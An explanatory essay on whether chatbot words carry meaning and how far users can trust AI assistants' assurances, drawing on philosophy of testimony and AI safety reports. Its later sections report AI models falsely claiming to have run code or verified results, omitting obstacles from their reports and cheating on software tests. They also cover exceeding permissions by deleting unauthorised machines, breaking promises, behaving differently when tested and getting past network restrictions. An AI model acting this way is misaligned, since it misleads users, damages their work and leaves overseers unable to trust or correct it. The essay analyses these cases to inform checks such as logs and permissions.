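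*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that chatbots probably lack the intentions in question, but denies that meaning depends on them, even for people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false about rats. If a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally texts a nurse, and the nurse does a test, she can fairly say she followed his instructions.

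According to the paper, what a statement is about depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and how that word descends from earlier uses. Sita's statement was about an animal because she selected the word for the animal. Language models also select words, and those words descend from human uses in the training text. The paper compares this with a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

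The paper argues that even pronouns get their reference from rules of language rather than from the speaker's intentions. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," the speaker obviously means Thatcher by "her," yet the sentence sounds like a mistake. The paper attributes this to the parallel between the two halves, which forces "her" to refer to Reagan. If such rules determine reference, an assistant's "it" can refer to Paris whether or not the assistant intends it to.

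One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments fails as it stands. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or sport. The vector is the same when the word enters the network, but attention then changes it to fit the surrounding text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* cites evidence that models distinguish subtle differences in word meaning this way.

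A better argument involves English\*, an imaginary language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text were the same, a model trained on English\* would produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so the outputs don't seem to depend on what the words mean. But this is compatible with the rival account, which locates meaning partly in the history of the words, and that history differs between the two communities. Similarly, a banknote that matches a real one in every detail can still be a forgery because of its history.

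The rival account also has a gap, because it needs to show that words can have meaning when whoever produces them intends nothing. The person who said "rats" and the doctor who texted the wrong number both intended to say something in English, so their cases show only that words can mean something the speaker didn't intend. The chess program helps to supply the missing support, and it makes the view that an assistant's words are meaningful the more plausible one.

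Even so, meaningful words aren't enough for common ground. The paper considers the same dialogue produced by a demon with a human-like mind, a simple program that stitches together passages of existing text, or a real chatbot. It holds that the words would mean the same in all three cases. But the demon could accept what the user said, while the simple program presumably couldn't. The paper itself leaves open whether a chatbot means or asserts anything by its sentences.

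A conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025 shows that a language model's words can be meaningful even when the common ground they imply is missing. She sent ChatGPT links to her essays so that it could help her choose some for a literary agent. It called one "a stunning piece", although it hadn't retrieved the text. Its "it" and "them" referred to her essays clearly enough to suggest that they were discussing something both had read. When she became suspicious and asked whether it was reading the essays, it claimed to be reading "every word" and quoted lines that she hadn't written.

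### Whether the answer depends on the framework

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests that these disputes persist because each theory of meaning treats its own requirements as conditions for using language at all. Followers of Grice require communicative intentions, and causal theorists require causal links between words and the things they are about. Leighton recommends starting from what the theories have in common and adding a further requirement only if it helps with the question at hand.

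Their common feature is that sentences play a role in reasoning. "The capital of France is Paris" implies that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital. The philosopher Huw Price calls this i-representation, with "i" for inferential. He contrasts it with e-representation, with "e" for environmental, in which something tracks its surroundings, as a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in a tank. Leighton thinks that language models' sentences clearly have the inferential kind, and that whether they have the environmental kind depends on the theory.

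Leighton's own minimal requirement for sentences to be about the world is that people are entitled to treat them that way. People have this entitlement only if they can challenge the sentences, correct them and check them against the facts. A user can check "Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin" in the leaflet that comes with the drug. The entitlement comes from this shared practice, so the model doesn't need beliefs or intentions.

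Leighton therefore asks in what senses, and for what purposes, language models take part in language, rather than whether they really speak. Leighton answers that they respond to the norms of conversation, for example by adjusting when someone corrects them, but don't own those norms, because they don't treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them accountable for.

Whether a model that responds to norms without owning its claims can share common ground depends on the account of common ground. Armstrong's account requires little more than responsiveness directed at a particular partner, so such a model might still qualify. Geurts's account requires each party to be answerable to the other, and on that account the model is more like a stenographer who records other people's commitments.

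But the accounts of common ground also disagree about conversations between people, such as whether the driver's hint at a bribe became common ground with the police officer. Such cases can give us reasons to prefer one account to another, so the accounts aren't just tools for different purposes. Choosing an account doesn't change what the assistant will do about the allergy next week.

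## When to trust an assistant's assurances

Assistants often make statements that invite users to rely on their word, such as "I've checked your list of medicines", "I ran the tests" or "I'll remember that". These assurances usually save the user some work. For example, someone who believes the assistant has checked the list probably won't go through it again with a pharmacist. So users have to decide how much to trust an assurance, even if nobody has settled whether assistants can be parties to common ground.

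### Relying and trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could rely on them to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Deciding to Believe* (1994) distinguishes trust from reliance by how people are ready to react. If you trust a friend to collect you from the station, you rely on her to come and are ready to feel betrayed if she doesn't. A driver whose car won't start may be furious, but he doesn't normally feel betrayed by it.

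Katherine Hawley argues in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that trusting someone to do something means believing she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment. Distrusting her also involves believing she has the commitment, but not relying on her to meet it. If she has no commitment, neither attitude is appropriate.

Users can trust assistants in Holton's and Hawley's senses, since some feel betrayed by a wrong answer and some believe that the assistant owes them a right one. But if assistants can't have commitments, both trust and distrust in these senses rest on a mistake. A user who thinks of the assistant as a kitchen scale that may be slightly off, and who double-checks its answers, is deciding how far to rely on it without trusting or distrusting it. That decision depends on how often the assistant is right.

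### What a speaker's word adds

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran defends the assurance view of testimony, which is philosophers' term for learning from what other people say. On this view, a speaker's word can give the hearer a kind of reason that an instrument's reading can't. A photograph of a box of tablets is evidence of what is printed on the label, whatever the photographer intended. But when a pharmacist tells a patient that the tablets contain penicillin, she makes herself answerable for the truth of what she says. For Moran, this is part of the patient's reason to believe her.

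In *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Edward Hinchman describes telling people things as inviting them to trust the speaker. This would explain why the pharmacist might feel slighted if the patient thanked her and then asked her colleague the same question.

Jennifer Lackey objects that eavesdroppers can learn just as much. Someone in the queue who overhears the pharmacist also learns that the tablets contain penicillin, although she has given that person no assurance. This suggests that the patient and the eavesdropper both gain knowledge because the pharmacist is reliable. But only the patient can complain, "You told me." If an assistant can't commit itself, its user is in much the same position as the eavesdropper. The user can learn from what it says but has no claim against it if it is wrong, though they may have one against the company that runs it.

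Almotahari suggests that language models may pass on knowledge the way reliable clocks do. He cites Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, which we can learn from by observing. He also quotes an objection from Freiman and Miller, who point out that passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. They ask why the computer's announcement isn't an assertion if the employee's is.

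One answer is that the airport takes responsibility for the announcement in both cases, as the railway does for its recorded request about the doors. "I've checked your list of medicines" is different because it reports what the assistant just did. The company may be liable if the report is false, but nobody there knows whether the assistant checked the list.

If the assistant is only an indicator, its assurance is worth as much as the evidence it provides. Let $D$ mean that the assistant did the work and $A$ that it says it did. By Bayes's theorem,

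$$P(D \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(A \mid D)\,P(D) + P(A \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)}$$

Suppose an assistant does the work 90 per cent of the time and always says so when it has. If it also claims success after half of its failures, its assurance raises the probability that it did the work from 90 to about 95 per cent. If it claims success after every failure, the probability stays at 90 per cent. A very capable assistant can therefore be right nearly every time it says "Done", even though the claim gives the user no evidence that it did the work.

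### What would make each assurance good

Assurances differ in what has to be the case for users to rely on them safely, and in how users can check.

| What the assurance is about | Example | What would make it good | What the user could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin" | The assistant is accurate on this subject | The leaflet in the packet, or a pharmacist |
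| Finished work | "I ran the tests" | The tests ran, and the report leaves out nothing important | The software's log of commands and results, or a second run |
| Future conduct | "I won't touch that folder" | Something keeps the assistant out of the folder later | The folder's access settings, its history of changes and a backup |
| Memory | "I'll remember your allergy" | The software saves the remark and retrieves it when it matters | The list of saved memories, or a question in a new chat |
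| Its own rules | "I'm not allowed to recommend a brand" | The assistant's instructions contain such a rule | The instructions, if the company publishes them |

An assistant's assurances about its rules are sometimes easy to check. Anthropic, for example, publishes its instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *Wer spricht da?* ("Who is speaking?"; Schlangen, 2026) includes an extract from them. But companies that build products on a model usually add their own instructions, which users can't see. Training also shapes a model's behaviour in ways that no written rule describes. An assistant that says "I never just tell people what they want to hear" is describing its own tendencies, and tests of sycophancy are better evidence of those than its assurance.

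Under one rule in the extract, Claude avoids the words "genuinely" and "honestly". People use these words to give extra assurance, but a developer can remove them with a single line of instructions without changing how honest the answers are. Users can therefore learn very little from whether the words appear.

### Reports of finished work

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce tested whether models tell the truth about their own work. Its researchers talked to an early version of OpenAI's o3, then had an automated investigator hold many more conversations with it. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, but it often claimed to have run some, sometimes on a laptop outside the chat. In one conversation it gave the user a long number and said it had tested the number and found it to be prime. When the user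 pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error instead of admitting that it had run no test.

Transluce suggested that this happened partly because the software removed the model's private reasoning, written before each reply, before the next turn. When the user asked how it had found the number, the model had no record to consult, like the chatbot that made excuses for its wrong laptop links. Asking an assistant "Did you really check?" is a poor test because the answer may have no better basis than the original claim.

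Transluce searched for failures, so its report doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which models were asked about scientific charts after the images had been removed. o3 confidently described the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. In conversations chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better in both comparisons, but the situation also mattered a great deal, because a model is much more likely to make a false claim when something it needs is missing.

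Newer models haven't always been better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, describes misaligned behaviour by the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of the company's internal use. In one example, the model decided to write in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified.

*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found similar problems when it gave the model software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate METR had seen in any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR normally estimates how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the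 estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. A user faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale when an assistant says "All the tests pass". This may be true even if the program doesn't work, because the assistant may have cheated.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model reported its own work. It had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that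 it hadn't quite met the bar on either scope or "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and was less likely than earlier models to stop early. So it was more likely to have done the work, but its reports had become less informative, and a user who judged it only by its results might not have noticed that the reports had got worse.

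OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to find the cause of the problems and then train the model further by rewarding correct behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

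The successor still has the problem of incomplete reports. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether they report their work better than the shelved GPT-6.1.

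Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose three of a program's forty tests won't start, and an assistant runs the other thirty-seven and reports, "I ran the tests and they passed." A generous reader could call this true, but a programmer who relied on it might release a broken program. Asking "Which tests did you not run?" would at least make it harder for the assistant to mislead without saying something false, and the programmer could check the answer against the log.

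Independent results for GPT-6.2 Astra look better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often models got a high score by exploiting a gap in the evaluation instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, compared with 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large make it unreasonable to trust all AI assistants equally.

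Even the low figure needs some caution. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, according to the summary that thezvi quotes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. METR had already warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and it found the obviousness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring.

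### Promises about later conduct

An assurance such as "I won't touch that folder" is about the future, so the user can't check it against a log when the assistant gives it. The best available evidence is how well assistants keep to limits that users set. In another case from the GPT-5.6 system card, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed processes that were still running, and later admitted that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

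OpenAI reported a large improvement when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In one of its tests, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra did so much less often once the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that a lack of observed failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

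These tests measure whether models respect other people's limits, not whether they keep their own promises. Making a promise might make a model slightly more likely to keep it, because the promise stays in the transcript and models rely heavily on what they have already said. But the promise would then work as a reminder, and only while it remained in the context window.

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, shows another way a machine's promises can fail. It combined a language model with a planning program to play the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate privately, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and are free to break their promises. Meta designed Cicero to write messages that matched its planned moves, but Cicero revised its plans as negotiations went on. It could therefore offer a player an alliance that fitted its plan at the time, then attack that player later because a different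 plan looked better.

A later change of plan doesn't explain every false assurance. In *AI deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, had already agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea when it told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there.

*GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a smaller case from a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business and tried to maximize profit. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to pay it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". People have second thoughts too, but a promise is supposed to settle the matter. If the promiser still weighs keeping the promise against profit, the customer has little more than a forecast of what the promiser will do.

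The Cicero and vending machine cases don't show how often assistants keep their promises. Both systems had goals that competed with their users' or customers' interests. An assistant helping someone tidy a hard drive may have no such goal, but it may have an instruction to free up space. A user who hears "I won't touch that folder" should therefore ask what else the assistant is trying to do, and whether leaving the folder alone might conflict with it.

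### How wording affects users

People have little direct information about how reliable an assistant is, so its wording influences how much they trust it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

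Expressions of doubt can reduce this overconfidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

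Phrases like "I'm not sure" help only if an assistant uses them where its claims are doubtful. If it put one before every sentence, users couldn't tell doubtful claims from safe ones and would soon learn to skip the phrase.

The word "I" can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. Cohn and colleagues, in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), had 2,165 Americans use a simulated assistant that called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants who read "I" rated its information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Hearing the answers as well as reading them had a more general effect, making the system seem more humanlike and its information more accurate.

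### Checking soon, and sounding less like a person

Schlangen recommends using chatbots where their claims will soon be tested. An assurance such as "This is the correct solution" does little harm if the user is about to run the program anyway. The advice works well for code, arithmetic, and directions given in a room where both the user and the system can see the result.

If an assistant tells a user with a penicillin allergy that amoxicillin is safe, taking a tablet would be a quick but dangerous test, so the user has to check with an independent source first. If the assistant promises to remember the allergy, the user normally finds out whether it did only days later, when they may have forgotten making the request. But they can check sooner by opening a new chat and asking, "What am I allergic to?" A correct answer would show that the software had saved the allergy, but not that it would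 retrieve it when the user didn't mention allergies.

Schlangen doubts several other remedies. Even accuracy above 95 per cent helps mainly with trivia, since most knowledge doesn't consist of isolated facts, and it still guarantees nothing. Training a chatbot to be more virtuous, for instance by having it disagree more, doesn't give the user anyone to hold responsible. He also thinks that adding a source to every claim doesn't help users, because the chatbot may be wrong about the source too.

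This last objection applies to a source that the assistant only names. A link is more useful if the user opens it and reads the source, but many people won't. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule on bereavement fares, but a customer still relied on the chatbot's version.

Schlangen also wants people to understand that talking to a chatbot isn't ordinary conversation. He thinks "ChatGPT can make errors" is the wrong warning, presumably because people make errors too, so users can still think of the chatbot as a fallible person. He suggests telling users to trust a chatbot as much as they would "trust a conversation in a dream", or comparing it to an actor in improvised theatre who takes suggestions from the audience. The dream comparison goes too far if users take it literally, since nobody should expect a dream to answer medical questions correctly most of the time, but it does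 convey that nobody in the conversation has committed to being right.

Schlangen's more practical proposal is to design systems that don't look or sound like people. A chatbot could call itself "this machine" and avoid verbs such as "think" and "feel". A spoken assistant could use artificial signals instead of breathing sounds, and wouldn't interrupt. He leaves researchers to find out which of these cues work without making conversations stiff and annoying.

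The experiments on wording support this only in part. Voices and first-person pronouns can make people think a system is more accurate, as he would expect. But the phrase "I'm not sure, but" protected users better than the impersonal phrase, so a ban on "I" might remove a useful warning. Designers could test alternatives such as "This machine often gets drug names wrong", which expresses doubt about the system without suggesting a person.

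The rule would help most with assurances. "I'll keep that in mind" could become "Saved to memory: allergic to penicillin", with a link to the entry. The software should display that line only after saving the entry, so that the model can't produce it on its own. Users would lose the impression that someone had made them a promise, but they would find out whether the system had stored the allergy.

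In *Wer spricht da?*, Schlangen also recommends protecting sources of knowledge that don't depend on AI, and teaching people to work without it so that they can still check what it produces. Every check on an assistant's facts relies on this kind of independence, so a pharmacist who looked up the answer with the same assistant wouldn't be giving a second opinion.

### Logs and permissions

A log that the software writes whenever the assistant uses a tool can replace an assurance about finished work. If the log shows that the test command ran at 14:02 and ended with three errors, that is good evidence whatever the assistant says. But if the model writes the log, the log is only another assurance. The same is true of a summary written by the model, which most people will read instead when the log runs to thousands of lines. A well-designed assistant could attach the relevant line of the log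 to each claim about its work, so that users could check the claims that mattered to them.

A model's written reasoning is a weaker record than a log of actions that the model can't rewrite, because models can sometimes change their reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could do this on instruction. For moderately long passages, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent, according to Financial Express. The newer model could also sometimes shorten or alter its reasoning when it knew that someone was monitoring it, though OpenAI said this doesn't mean that the model routinely deceives users.

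Logs also have limits. A log can show that forty tests ran, but not whether they were the right tests. And it can't stop an assistant from breaking a promise about its conduct, because it records an action, such as deleting a folder, only after it happens.

If a user denies an assistant permission to access a folder, its promise not to touch the folder hardly matters. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Bloomberg reports that after an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on network access, the company paused training for its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxes (closed environments for running models), blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside efforts to align the models.

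The agent that got past the restrictions also shows that enforced limits can fail. They work best when they are simple and the assistant cannot change them. A user who denies access to a folder but lets the assistant edit the access settings is again relying on the assistant's assurance that it will stay out.

Restrictions also make an assistant less useful. Digital Trends reports that Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If an assistant had to ask before every action, its user would soon click "yes" without reading. It makes more sense to require permission for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending messages and spending money, and to let the assistant do the rest.

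Permissions have little control over what an assistant says, and can't stop a general-purpose assistant from telling an allergic user that amoxicillin is safe. A clinic can do more, because it controls what happens after the advice. Its prescribing software could block amoxicillin for any patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. That would protect the patient even if the assistant had forgotten its promise, but only if the allergy had been added to the patient's record.
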